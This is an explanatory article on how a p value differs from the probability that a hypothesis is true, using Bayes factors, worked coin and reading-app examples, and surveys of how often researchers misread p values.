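# P values and the probability that a hypothesis is true

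## What do a p value and the probability of a hypothesis each measure?

A p value, which researchers report with the result of a statistical test, is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as theirs if a particular hypothesis is true. That hypothesis is usually that there is nothing to find, for example that a drug does not work or that two groups do not differ. A p value of .03 means that if the drug did nothing, about 3 in 100 studies of the same design would give a result at least as extreme. By a well-established convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is .05 or less. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of ten years of attempted reform, about 96% of biomedical papers with p values contain at least one below .05.

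Most readers of a study want to know the probability of a hypothesis, such as how likely it is that the drug does nothing, given what the study found. A p value of .03 does not mean that this probability is 3%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that many people think it does, including people with advanced statistical training. The two numbers are sometimes close and sometimes far apart, and converting one to the other requires information that a p value does not contain.

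### A test, step by step

Throughout their review, Patra and Jha use the example of a school district that wants to know whether a reading app helps children to read. Suppose the district forms 784 pairs of pupils of similar ability and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which child uses the app for a term. (This design and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) All the children then take the same test, and for each pair the district subtracts the partner's score from the app user's score. It knows the standard deviation of such differences from earlier years and uses it as the unit of measurement.

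The null hypothesis is the hypothesis being tested, here that the app's average effect is zero. It is an exact null hypothesis, which many statisticians call a point null, because it specifies a single value. The district could instead have tested the hypothesis that the app does not help, which includes zero and every harmful effect. The alternative hypothesis is what the district takes to be true if the null hypothesis is false.

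A test statistic summarizes in one number how far the data are from what the null hypothesis predicts. Suppose the average difference is 0.07 in favour of the app. An average over 784 pairs would vary between otherwise identical studies with a standard deviation of 1/√784, or 1/28, which statisticians call the standard error. Dividing 0.07 by 1/28 gives z = 1.96, so the result lies 1.96 standard errors above zero.

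If the null hypothesis is true, z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This curve has 2.5% of its area above 1.96 and another 2.5% below −1.96. A one-sided p value counts extreme results in only one direction, so for "the app helps" it is .025. A two-sided p value counts both directions, so it is .05.

The significance level, α, is the cut-off for calling a result significant. It is easily confused with the p value, but Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that α is set when a study is designed and does not depend on the data, whereas the p value is calculated from the data. A researcher who always uses α = .05 will get a false positive in 5% of the studies in which the null hypothesis is true. This does not mean that 5% of all studies, or 5% of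 significant results, are false positives.

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a stated effect is real. A test has a different power for each possible effect size. If the app truly adds 0.1 standard deviations, z will scatter around 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, and 80% of the time it will exceed 1.96. If the true effect is half as large, power drops to about 29%. The figure of 784 comes from this calculation in *This came up in class today and I wanted to repost it* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. The post also casts doubt on how well researchers choose their stated effects. If studies had the 80% power claimed in grant applications, p values such as .0005 and .0001 would be common, with about a quarter of p values falling below .0005 on the normal curve. Such values are not common, which suggests that many of the assumed effects are too large.

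Textbooks tend to pass over the other assumptions in a p value. The calculation assumes not only the null hypothesis but everything else in the statistical model, including that the coin tosses were fair, that one pair's result did not affect another's, and that nobody ran several analyses and picked the most favorable. Greenland and colleagues therefore describe the p value as a test of the whole set of assumptions. A small p value means that the data would be unusual if all of them held, but it does not show which of them failed. Looking at the data more than once can by itself produce many false positives. Patra and Jha simulated a two-group study in which the researcher checks the data 100 times and claims an effect if p ever falls below .05. When there was no effect, 37.6% of the simulated studies ended in a false positive.

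### Two meanings of "probability"

When the district computes p = .05, "probability" means a long-run frequency. If the district repeated the study over and over with an app that does nothing, one study in twenty would give a z at least 1.96 from zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) connects this meaning with classical or frequentist statistics, the tradition that significance tests come from.

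In this sense the null hypothesis has no meaningful probability. The app's average effect is either zero or not, and this doesn't vary from term to term. *The Bayesian statistical paradigm*, a set of course notes, sets out the argument that hypotheses about a parameter concern fixed features of the world, so nobody should assign probabilities to them. The conclusion follows if probabilities can only describe how often things happen. Someone who uses the word "probability" more broadly can accept that the effect is fixed and still reject the conclusion.

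In its wider use, probability means degree of belief. A person can be 75% sure that the app works, even though it either does or doesn't. On one influential account, giving a hypothesis a probability of 3/4 means being willing to pay up to $0.75 for a contract that pays $1 if the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody could ever cash such a contract for a statistical hypothesis, because data never settle one conclusively. Other accounts tie degrees of belief to accuracy or logic instead of bets. On all of these accounts a hypothesis can have a probability, and Bayesian statistics is the body of methods for revising that probability as data come in.

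Both meanings are legitimate, but each tradition has a limitation. Frequentist methods don't require a starting probability for the hypothesis, but they also don't produce a probability that it is true. Bayesian methods do produce that probability, which is the one readers want, but they require a starting probability, and two competent people may choose different ones.

A frequency can sometimes stand in for the probability that a hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example of Ronald Fisher's, in which a student claims to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares five cups, tossing a coin for each, and the student gets all five right. A student who was only guessing would do this once in 32 tries, or about 3% of the time. If students all over the country took the same test, some fraction of those who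 passed would really have the ability, and that fraction is a frequency. The 3% is only the pass rate among guessers, so it isn't enough to calculate this fraction, which also depends on how common the ability was among all the students tested.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining how common, or how credible, a hypothesis was beforehand with what the data add. It is easiest to handle in odds. The odds of a hypothesis against its rival are its probability divided by the rival's. Write H₀ for the null hypothesis, H₁ for the alternative, and read the upright bar as "given":

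P(H₁ | data) / P(H₀ | data) = [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₀)]

or, in words,

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds before anyone sees the data, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor, which multiplies the prior odds to give the posterior odds, is how many times more probable the data are under the alternative than under the null hypothesis. A factor above 1 favours the alternative, and a factor below 1 favours the null. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so odds of 4 (4 to 1) make a probability of 4/5. This works when the two hypotheses are the only ones being considered, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

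In the tea-tasting example, let the null hypothesis be that the student is guessing, with a 1/2 chance of being right on each cup, and the alternative be that the student has an ability that raises the chance to 3/4. The probability of five correct answers is 1/32 under the null hypothesis and (3/4)⁵ = 243/1024 under the alternative. The Bayes factor is the second probability divided by the first, which is 243/32, or about 7.6. Suppose we think the ability rather unlikely beforehand and give it a prior probability of 1/3, or prior odds of 1/2. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives posterior odds of 243/64, or about 3.8, so the posterior probability of the ability is 243/307, or 79%. The probability that the student is guessing is therefore still 21%, even though the p value is 3%.

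Bayesian researchers commonly report the Bayes factor rather than the posterior odds. Navarro and Foxcroft, in a statistics textbook, attribute this to differences in researchers' priors. The Bayes factor measures how much the data change the odds, and readers can multiply it by their own prior odds to get the posterior odds.

The theorem also shows that P(data | hypothesis) and P(hypothesis | data) are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a lottery, though without numbers. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, so a given ticket wins an honest draw with probability one in a million. Suppose also that one ticket-holder in ten million can rig the draw and is then certain to win. A win is a million times more probable for a cheat than for an honest player, so the Bayes factor is a million. But the prior odds of cheating were one to ten million,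 so the posterior odds are about 1 to 10, and the probability that the winner is honest is roughly 91%. Reading the one-in-a-million figure as the probability of honesty neglects how rare cheats are, which is why philosophers and psychologists call the error the base-rate fallacy.

### Five tosses of a coin

The tea and lottery examples kept the alternative hypothesis the same. In *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026) hold the data fixed and vary the alternative. In their example, someone tosses a coin five times and gets five heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The one-sided p value is the probability of five heads from a fair coin, (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about .031, since no result with more heads is possible.

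What an onlooker should now believe depends on the other possible explanations. One possibility is that the coin has heads on both sides. Such a coin is certain to give five heads, so the data are 32 times as probable under this alternative as under the null hypothesis, and the Bayes factor is 32.

A milder suspicion is that the person always starts with the coin heads up, which is known to make heads slightly more likely. Aust and colleagues represent this with a probability of heads of about .515, give or take .008, based on an earlier experimental estimate. Such a person gets five heads only a little more often than a fair tosser does, so the Bayes factor is about 1.17 and the data hardly distinguish the two. The p value is .031 under either suspicion, because an alternative hypothesis affects a p value only by determining which direction counts as extreme, and both suspicions are that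 heads is more likely.

If the last toss comes up tails instead, the p value has to count every result at least as extreme as four heads, which means four heads or five. There are five ways to get exactly four heads and one way to get five, so p = 6/32, or about .19, which is unremarkable by the usual standards. But a two-headed coin cannot land tails, so the Bayes factor for that hypothesis drops from 32 to 0, and the null hypothesis is more probable than this alternative at any prior odds. For the slightly biased tosser, the Bayes factor barely changes, from 1.17 to about 1.09.

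| | Five heads | Four heads, then tails |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided p value | .031 | .19 |
| Bayes factor for a two-headed coin over a fair toss | 32 | 0 |
| Bayes factor for a slightly biased tosser over a fair toss | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Probability of a fair toss, if a two-headed coin was equally probable beforehand | 3% | 100% |
| Probability of a fair toss, if a biased tosser was equally probable beforehand | 46% | 48% |

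The 3% in the fourth row nearly equals the p value only because of the example chosen, so it doesn't support the common reading. Five heads is the most extreme result possible, so the p value equals the probability of the data under the null hypothesis, and the two-headed coin gives those data a probability of exactly 1. Aust and colleagues warn that the match disappears with different data or a different alternative. It also depends on the prior odds. If one coin in ten thousand has two heads, the probability that the coin is fair is still 99.7% after five heads in a row.

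A p value is the probability, under the null hypothesis H₀, of the observed data or anything more extreme, so it usually differs from P(data | H₀). For example, if a coin lands heads four times in five tosses, the probability of exactly four heads is 5/32 under the null hypothesis that the coin is fair. The one-sided p value is 6/32 because it also includes the probability of five heads. A Bayes factor uses only the observed data.

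### What a conversion needs

In the school district example, z is 1.96 and the two-sided p value is .05. To calculate the probability that the app does nothing, we first need a rival hypothesis specific enough to give the data a probability. "The app has some effect" is too vague to produce a Bayes factor without more detail. MIT's *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I* (2014), a course reading, calls a hypothesis simple if it completely specifies the distribution of the data and composite if it does not. "The average effect is zero" is simple here because the district knows the standard deviation, while "the app has some effect" is composite.

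To make it usable, somebody has to state the spread of effects that the rival predicts: which sizes are probable if the app does something, and how probable each is. The answer can change the verdict completely. If the rival says that the effect is exactly 0.1 standard deviations, the figure from the power calculation, z = 1.96 gives a Bayes factor of about 4.8 in favour of an effect. If it says exactly 0.2, the same data favour the null hypothesis by about 110 to 1, because an app that good should have produced a z near 5.6. A more cautious rival might spread its bets over a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that small effects in either direction are the most probable and large ones rare. That yields a Bayes factor of about 1.8. The p value is .05 every time. (The number of pupils matters as well, since it decides how many standard errors a given effect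 is worth.)

The last quantity needed to calculate the probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability. With the Bayes factor of 4.8, if the district thought an effect of 0.1 and no effect equally probable beforehand, the null hypothesis has a 17% probability after the result. If nine apps in ten do nothing and the tenth adds 0.1, that probability is 65%, so the null hypothesis is still more probable than not despite the significant result. Power cannot replace the prior, because it measures how often a test would detect an effect if the effect were real, not how often such effects are real.

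### The statement of 2016

Statisticians already knew all of this when the American Statistical Association, the largest professional body in the field, issued its first formal position on a matter of statistical practice. In February 2014 a retired professor, George Cobb, had asked on one of the association's forums why so many colleges teach p = .05. The answer was that scientists and journal editors use it, and they use it because colleges taught it to them. The association's board asked its executive director, Ron Wasserstein, to gather experts of differing views, and 20 of them met for two days in October 2015. The statement appeared in early 2016 in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, with an introduction in which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) wrote that it contained nothing new and that decades of earlier warnings had done little good. The argument continued. According to Patra and Jha,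 a special issue with 43 papers on what should come next followed in 2019, and in 2021 a task force of the association insisted that p values remain valid tools if researchers apply and interpret them properly.

The second of the statement's six principles is that a p value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis under study is true, or the probability that random chance alone produced the data. A p value is "a statement about data in relation to a specified hypothetical explanation", not about the explanation itself. Greenland and colleagues show that reading it as the probability of chance is the same error as reading it as the probability of a hypothesis, because to say that chance alone produced a result is to say that the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test are true. The p value is calculated by assuming that all of these are true, so it cannot also be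 the probability that they are.

The principle rules out one interpretation of a p value but doesn't provide a way to calculate the probability that a hypothesis is true. The statement's drafters left out alternative hypotheses and power to keep the text simple, which Wasserstein and Lazar admit did not please everyone in the group. The statement does list Bayes factors and other Bayesian methods among the approaches that some statisticians prefer. According to the statement, these approaches may address more directly whether a hypothesis is correct, but all of them rely on further assumptions.

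## Why do so many researchers read a p value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true?

Researchers who study this mistake call it the inverse probability fallacy. Psychologists and doctors have been testing their colleagues on it for about forty years, usually with a short list of statements to mark true or false. People who cite these surveys tend to quote the share of respondents who made any error, often around 90%. The share who made this particular error is lower and varies a lot with the wording of the question.

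### The surveys

Michael Oakes designed the questionnaire that most later surveys copied, and published his results in 1986. Seventy British academic psychologists read about an experiment that compared a treatment group with a control group and gave p = .01. Oakes asked which of six statements followed logically from this result:

- You have absolutely disproved the null hypothesis.
- You have found the probability of the null hypothesis being true.
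- You have absolutely proved your experimental hypothesis.
- You can deduce the probability of the experimental hypothesis being true.
- If you decide to reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that this is the wrong decision.
- If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the repetitions would be significant.

None of the statements follows, and the instructions included a warning that this was possible. *Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018) lists the answers for each statement. Although 97% of the psychologists marked at least one statement true, only 36% agreed that they had found the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

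Haller and Krauss (2002) gave the same six statements to psychologists and students at German universities. For *Interpretation of the p value* (2015), Badenes-Ribera, Frías-Navarro and colleagues wrote ten statements about a result of p = .001 and sent them to every academic psychologist they could find at Spain's public universities; 418 answered. In a 2016 survey, Badenes-Ribera and others asked similar questions in Italy and Chile.

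| Group (number of people) | Made any error | "The probability of the null hypothesis is known" | "The probability of the alternative is known" | "The probability of a wrong rejection is known" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British academic psychologists (70) | 97% | 36% | 66% | 86% |
| German teachers of statistics in psychology (30) | 80% | 17% | 33% | 73% |
| Other German psychology professors and lecturers (39) | 90% | 26% | 33% | 67% |
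| German psychology students (44) | 100% | 32% | 59% | 68% |
| Spanish academic psychologists (418) | 94% | 58% | 34% | not asked |
| Italian and Chilean methodology teachers (18) | 56% | 28% | 6% | not asked |
| Other Italian and Chilean psychologists (146) | 74% | 23% | 12% | not asked |

The last three columns describe almost the same belief. If there are only two hypotheses, the probability of one determines the probability of the other. Rejecting the null hypothesis is wrong only when it is true, so the probability that a rejection is wrong is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Yet 36% of Oakes's psychologists accepted the belief in one wording, 66% in another and 86% in a third, so no single figure describes how many researchers hold it.

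The largest of these surveys come from China. In *Beyond psychology*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,479 students and researchers in many fields, recruited through WeChat, about four statements adapted from Oakes. About 89% accepted at least one, with little difference between disciplines. Even among people who taught statistics, the rate was above 80%. Respondents' average confidence was above 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 for every statement. In a Chinese survey of 362 people published in 2018, 99% made at least one error. The Research's *hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students*, a review on an independent website, pools ten surveys of psychologists and finds that 87% of the 788 professionals made at least one error.

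Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022), in *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, questioned 64 members of Swedish societies for medical statistics and epidemiology, most of whom had a degree in statistics, and 75 doctoral students in medicine and pharmacy at Uppsala. Respondents read that a test had given p = .024 and chose one of three answers about the null hypothesis: the test proves that it is not true, shows that it is improbable, or does neither. Among the statisticians and epidemiologists, 73% chose "improbable", as did 53% of the students. A parallel question asked about the alternative hypothesis. Only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists and 10.7% of the students correctly chose "neither" both times.

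Many doctors make the same mistake. Gigerenzer describes a 1987 Danish survey in which 51% of 148 randomly chosen doctors took p < .05 to mean that the null hypothesis had a probability below .05. In a 2011 survey at three American teaching hospitals, 87% of 246 physicians chose an answer in which a significant result makes the null hypothesis probably false, the alternative probably true, or both.

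### What a true-or-false questionnaire can show

The share of people who make any error is a weak measure, because it would be high even if everyone guessed. Someone who tossed a coin for each of Oakes's six statements would wrongly accept at least one of them 98% of the time. With the four statements used in China, the figure would be 94%. The published rates of 97% and 89% are close to these figures.

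The answers to individual statements show that Oakes's psychologists were not guessing. Only 1% thought the test had absolutely disproved the null hypothesis, and 6% thought it had absolutely proved their own hypothesis. They knew that a test does not give certainty, but most thought it gives the probability of a hypothesis, at least when the statement was worded in certain ways.

Some of the questions are flawed. In the Spanish survey, 58% accepted that "the probability of the null hypothesis has been determined (p = 0.001)", but only 31% accepted that the probability of the null hypothesis, given the data, "is 0.01". The result in the survey was p = .001, so a respondent who equated p with the probability of the null hypothesis should have rejected the second statement for giving the wrong number. The lower figure may reflect attention to decimal places more than understanding.

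Survey authors have made the mistake too. Badenes-Ribera and colleagues counted it as correct to conclude from p = .001 that the differences "are not due to chance". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* disputes this, because a small p value does not establish that conclusion. The same review describes a Saudi survey that asked doctors what a p value is and offered three answers, all wrong. It gives no results for a Peruvian survey of 1,192 medical students, because several statements were unclear and the published article does not say which answers it counted as right.

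Choosing the answer with the word "improbable" in the Uppsala survey does not show that a respondent confuses the p value with the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A researcher who tests a treatment that already looked promising and gets p = .024 may reasonably combine the result with what was known before and conclude that the null hypothesis is improbable, without believing that its probability is 2.4%. Lytsy and colleagues concede that some respondents may not have read "improbable" in the technical sense, but maintain that the answer is wrong either way. They are right that the conclusion does not follow from the p value alone.

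The surveys also had low response rates, with replies from about 10% of the psychologists contacted in Spain and 7% in Italy and Chile. Gigerenzer suspects that people who are comfortable with statistics are more likely to answer, in which case the true error rates are higher than the surveys found.

One survey avoids most of these difficulties. In 2013 Anderson, Williams and Schulkin reported on a true-or-false question they had added to a national examination for American doctors training in obstetrics and gynecology. It asked directly whether a p value is the probability that the null hypothesis is correct, and 4,713 of the 4,961 trainees took part. According to Gigerenzer, 46% said "true", 42% said "false" and 12% gave no answer. This is probably the best single estimate of how common the mistake is in any profession. Doctors also make the mistake when a questionnaire doesn't suggest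 it. When Tam and colleagues asked 247 Australian general practitioners in 2018 to explain a p value in their own words, many described it as the probability of a hypothesis.

### An easy swap

The simplest explanation is that researchers want to know how probable their hypothesis is, and they take the p value as the answer. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies*, a 2026 paper that recommends Bayesian methods, calls the p value the inverse of what most researchers are interested in. Someone who tests whether a treatment works and gets a single probability from the software will naturally read it as the answer to their question.

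The fallacy is hard to notice in ordinary language. Many readers would think "if only chance were at work, a result like this would have a probability of 5%" means the same as "there is a 5% probability that only chance was at work", but the first defines a p value and the second is the fallacy. People rarely make this mistake when they know the relevant facts. Nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but nobody concludes that nearly all tall people are professional basketball players, because everyone knows there are far more tall people than professional players. Readers usually have no comparable knowledge about a scientific hypothesis, so they are less likely to notice the mistake.

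The fallacy also resembles the valid argument that if a hypothesis makes a result impossible and the result occurs, the hypothesis is false. But if the hypothesis only makes the result very improbable, it doesn't follow that the hypothesis is very improbable, as the example of the lottery winner showed. Ronald Fisher, who popularized significance tests, came close to inviting this mistake. *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)* (Hubbard and Bayarri, 2003) quotes a passage in which he wrote that after a small p value, either something exceptionally rare has happened or the theory is not true. Fisher was careful not to say how probable each of the two was, but a reader who has just seen a p value of .01 may take it as the probability that the theory is true.

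News coverage of the Higgs boson is a well-known example of this misreading. On 4 July 2012, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported a signal about five standard deviations above what known processes would produce. If there were no new particle, random variation would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. The New York Times reported that the likelihood that the signal was a chance fluctuation was less than one in 3.5 million, which turns the p value into the probability that there was no particle. The mistake did little harm because physicists had expected the particle for decades, so the probability of a fluke was tiny by any reasonable calculation. The same statement about an unexpected result could have been badly wrong.

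There is also a mathematical reason why the habit survives: in some one-sided problems, the misreading gives nearly the right number.

### Two theories taught as one

Hubbard and Bayarri blame the way statistics is taught. Most courses present significance testing as a single method, but it combines two theories whose inventors disagreed bitterly. Fisher's theory, from the 1920s, has only a null hypothesis, and a smaller p value means stronger evidence against it. A few years later, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a rule for choosing between two hypotheses. The researcher decides in advance how often the rule may wrongly reject a true null hypothesis (α) and how often it may miss a real effect. The decision then depends only on whether the result falls in the rejection region. These limits on error apply to the rule over many uses, and Neyman and Pearson wrote that no test of this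 kind could by itself give valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true.

In the combined version, a researcher sets α at .05, as Neyman and Pearson would, then calculates p = .01 and reports it as evidence, as Fisher would. Both numbers are called the "significance level", and both tend to be compared with .05. Hubbard and Bayarri argue that researchers therefore come to see p as a more precise α, an error rate that applies to their own result. A researcher who thinks the error rate for this rejection is 1% can easily commit the fallacy of concluding that the rejected hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. But α is the proportion of rejections among tests in which the null hypothesis is true, whereas the researcher wants to know how often the null hypothesis is true among tests in which it was rejected.

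The surveys fit this account quite well. Of the German statistics teachers, 17% agreed that a p value gives the probability of the null hypothesis, but 73% agreed that it gives the probability of wrongly rejecting it. More than four times as many teachers accepted the same belief when it was phrased as an error rate. Some of them may have been thinking of α, which a researcher does know in advance, but that would still be mixing up the two theories. Hubbard and Bayarri find the same confusion among professional statisticians, including in a 1975 article by Gibbons and Pratt meant to explain how to interpret p values.

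It is less clear how far textbooks are to blame. According to *The meaning of ‘statistical significance’ and of p-values*, a blog post, a 2019 study by Cassidy and colleagues found that 89% of the introductory psychology textbooks that define or explain statistical significance do so incorrectly. Williams (1999) reports that Gigerenzer counted nine different interpretations of the level of significance in a single textbook. But Hubbard and Bayarri say that most books, even elementary ones, warn against reading p as the probability of the null hypothesis. These claims may not conflict, since Cassidy and colleagues looked at general introductions to psychology, which spend only a few pages on statistics, and Hubbard and Bayarri were writing about statistics books. Hubbard and Bayarri also say that these books seldom show how much p can differ from the probability of the null hypothesis. A student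 could therefore remember the warning and still suppose that the mistake makes little practical difference.

Gigerenzer argues that psychology textbooks turned the combined theory into a "null ritual", in which researchers always test a null hypothesis of no effect, without saying what their own hypothesis predicts, and reject the null if p is below .05. He says researchers keep to the ritual because they believe it tells them what they want to know. He calls the belief that p is the probability of the null hypothesis, or that 1 − p is the probability of the alternative, "Bayesian wishful thinking", because the researcher hopes to get a Bayesian answer from a calculation that cannot give one.

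Gigerenzer rejects the rival view that researchers chase small p values simply because journals reward them. If that were so, he argues, researchers would still know what a p value means, and surveys show that many do not. They would also design studies with a good chance of finding an effect. Yet when Jacob Cohen examined a leading psychology journal in 1962, the median power to detect a medium-sized effect was 46%. A quarter of a century later, Gigerenzer and a colleague found a median of 37% in the journal's successor.

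This is good evidence that researchers are sincerely mistaken. The evidence that wishful thinking causes the mistake is weaker. Gigerenzer points out that all six of Oakes's statements exaggerate what a p value shows, but Oakes wrote them that way, so respondents had no chance to err in the other direction. The Chinese survey partly tests the wishful-thinking explanation, because Lyu and colleagues gave about half of their respondents a result few researchers would wish for (p = .21), with the statements reworded to match. Of these respondents, 86% made an error, compared with 92% of those given a significant result. Mixing up two conditional probabilities would produce errors in both groups, whatever result the researchers hoped for.

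Statistics courses can't be the only source either. Some surveys asked about confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible values that many journals now want alongside or instead of p values. Among Dutch first-year students who had never taken a course in statistical inference, 66% believed that the same 95% interval would contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments, as if the average varied between experiments while the interval stayed fixed. Among master's students who had taken such a course, 79% believed this. In Spain the corresponding figures were 71% and 63%. The students seem to have had the wrong idea before they took a course, and the courses did not reliably correct it.

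### Do teaching and warnings help?

Hardly anyone has tested this directly. Haller and Krauss complained in 2002 about how little research there was on teaching people out of these errors, which many considered impossible to correct. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covers 55 studies, including one from 2008 in which Kalinowski and colleagues compared two methods of teaching 120 Australian undergraduates to avoid the inverse probability fallacy. Most of the other evidence comes from comparing people with more training to people with less.

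In three of the surveys, respondents with more training tended to make fewer claims of proof, but not fewer claims about the probability of the null hypothesis.

| Less trained group → more trained group | Said that the result proves or disproves a hypothesis | Said that the null hypothesis is improbable, or that its probability is known |
|---|---|---|
| Danish doctors chosen at random → doctors on a research methods course | 20% → 6% | 51% → 54% |
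| Uppsala doctoral students → statisticians and epidemiologists | 24% → 9% | 53% → 73% |
| Other Spanish academic psychologists → methodology teachers | 63% → 36% | 58% → 58% |

Perhaps people learn that statistics never proves anything and fall back on the next strongest claim. The German results are a partial exception, since the statistics teachers accepted the plain version of the fallacy less often than the students did (17% against 32%), but those groups were small. The Danish course members did better in one respect, with 39% picking the correct meaning of p < .05, compared with 13% of the randomly chosen doctors. The difference came from people who would otherwise have said "proved" or "don't know". None of these comparisons is an experiment, and doctors who sign up for a course on research methods may have differed from other doctors before it began.

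Public warnings have had no visible effect so far. The reviewers found no obvious decline in misreadings after the debates of the past decade, which included the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, but they add that the surveys differ too much in their questions and respondents for a proper analysis of trends. The Uppsala survey, published in 2022, cannot show whether the statement had a lasting effect, because the invitations went out in May 2016, only weeks after it.

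Some reformers think training cannot remove the biases involved. Robert Calin-Jageman and Geoff Cumming wrote in 2019 that "Vulcans would probably use p-values perfectly; mere humans should seek safer alternatives." The usual alternative is the confidence interval, which helps with some errors. In Australian studies, 39% of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a test, but only 13% did so when they saw an interval. But readers can also commit the inverse probability fallacy with intervals, by believing there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside the particular interval a study has produced. In the Dutch survey, only 3% of 118 researchers recognized that all six statements about an interval were false.

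A small result from Uppsala suggests that people may be slower to treat a p value as the probability of a hypothesis when they have just read about a hypothesis they find hard to believe. Before the questions about p = .024, Lytsy and colleagues asked everyone to judge a clinical trial with a significant result. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, read that the trial tested "a new treatment". The other half read that it tested "a new homeopathic treatment", which most scientists would think very unlikely to work. Of those who read about homeopathy, 17% then answered both questions correctly, compared with 6% of the others. These percentages represent only 12 people and 4 people, and the researchers themselves call the finding tentative.

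## When does a p value match the probability that an effect goes the other way?

If a researcher considers all effects within a wide range about equally credible before a study, the one-sided p value from a test for a positive effect is almost exactly the posterior probability that the effect is zero or negative. The school district that tested a reading app got a one-sided p value of .025, so on these assumptions the probability that the app does not help is about 2.5%.

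### One curve in two positions

The district's one-sided p value is the area to the right of its estimate, 0.07, under a normal curve centred on zero whose standard deviation is the standard error, 1/28.

For a posterior probability, the district also needs a prior for the size of the effect. Under a flat prior, all sizes are equally credible, whether harmful or beneficial. Bayes' theorem weights each possible effect by its prior and by how probable it makes the data, so when the prior weights are equal, only the data matter. The result is a normal curve of the same width, now centred on the estimate of 0.07. The posterior probability that the app does not help is the area of this curve below zero. Zero is 1.96 standard errors below the centre, so the area is again .025. If θ is the true effect and Φ(x) is the area of the standard normal curve below x, then

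P(θ ≤ 0 | data) = Φ(−z) = one-sided p value.

This is half the two-sided p value of .05. Greenland and Poole (2013) show that, under a flat prior, the two-sided value is the probability that the estimate is closer to zero than to the true effect. For the app, that is the probability that the true effect is either below 0 or above 0.14, which no one would normally ask about.

The same method works for thresholds other than zero. The district might think the app is worth buying only if it adds at least 0.05. The estimate is 0.56 standard errors above that threshold, so the probability that the true effect falls short of it is 29%. The 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0 to 0.14, also has a 95% posterior probability of containing the true effect. Many researchers read intervals this way without any prior in mind. In *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, Stephens (2023) suggests treating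 this mistake as an unstated assumption that the prior is close to flat.

Statisticians have long known about the match. According to Greenland and Poole, it follows from results published in 1877, and William Gosset, the inventor of the t test, was among those who read p values this way before Fisher. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* quotes Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and a founder of Bayesian testing, as writing that the tail area gives the probability of getting the direction of a difference wrong, provided that the existence of a difference is not in question. Pratt, in *Comment* (1987), recalls arguing in 1965 that the one-sided p value will usually be close to the posterior probability. In 1973 Morris DeGroot constructed priors and alternative hypotheses for which the two are equal.

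### How flat is flat enough?

A prior that is flat over all possible effects is not a true probability distribution, because its total is infinite rather than 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper. It is also absurd if taken literally. In Greenland and Poole's example of a chemotherapy for brain cancer, a flat prior makes it as credible that the drug prevents practically every death, or causes practically every death, as that it makes no difference.

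The prior only needs to be nearly flat around the estimate. Stephens takes a condition from the statistician Leonard Savage that the prior should vary by at most a few per cent within five standard errors of the estimate, and should never be enormously higher outside that range. For the reading app, that range is about −0.11 to 0.25, so the district would have to find a loss of 0.1 about as credible as a gain of 0.25, and both about as credible as an effect near zero. Someone who expects most reading apps to make little difference does not have a prior like that.

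### The smallest probability that a symmetric prior allows

In *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (1987), Casella and Berger considered a much larger class of priors. They tested the null hypothesis that an effect is zero or negative against the alternative that it is positive, and looked for the lowest posterior probability that any prior in the class could give the null hypothesis.

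Their main theorem assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically around the true effect and that a larger estimate never shifts the evidence towards a smaller effect. Statisticians call the second condition a monotone likelihood ratio, and the normal curve satisfies both. The theorem also assumes that the prior is symmetric about zero with a single peak there, so that a benefit and a harm of the same size are equally credible and large effects are no more credible than small ones. If the estimate is positive, no prior of this kind gives the null hypothesis a posterior probability below the one-sided p value, and some give a probability as close to it as one likes.

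The proof begins with priors that are flat between −k and k and zero everywhere else. Any symmetric prior with a single peak is a mixture of such priors with different widths. The posterior probability from a mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities from its parts, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The remaining step is to find the width that gives the lowest probability.

Casella and Berger show that the probability is lowest at one extreme of width or the other, never in between. When k is close to 0, the probability is close to 1/2, because a tiny benefit and a tiny harm would produce almost the same data. As k increases without limit, the prior approaches the flat prior and the probability approaches p. For the reading app, the probability is 14% if the prior extends one standard error either side of zero, 4.8% if it extends two, 2.9% if it extends three and 2.5%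 if it extends five.

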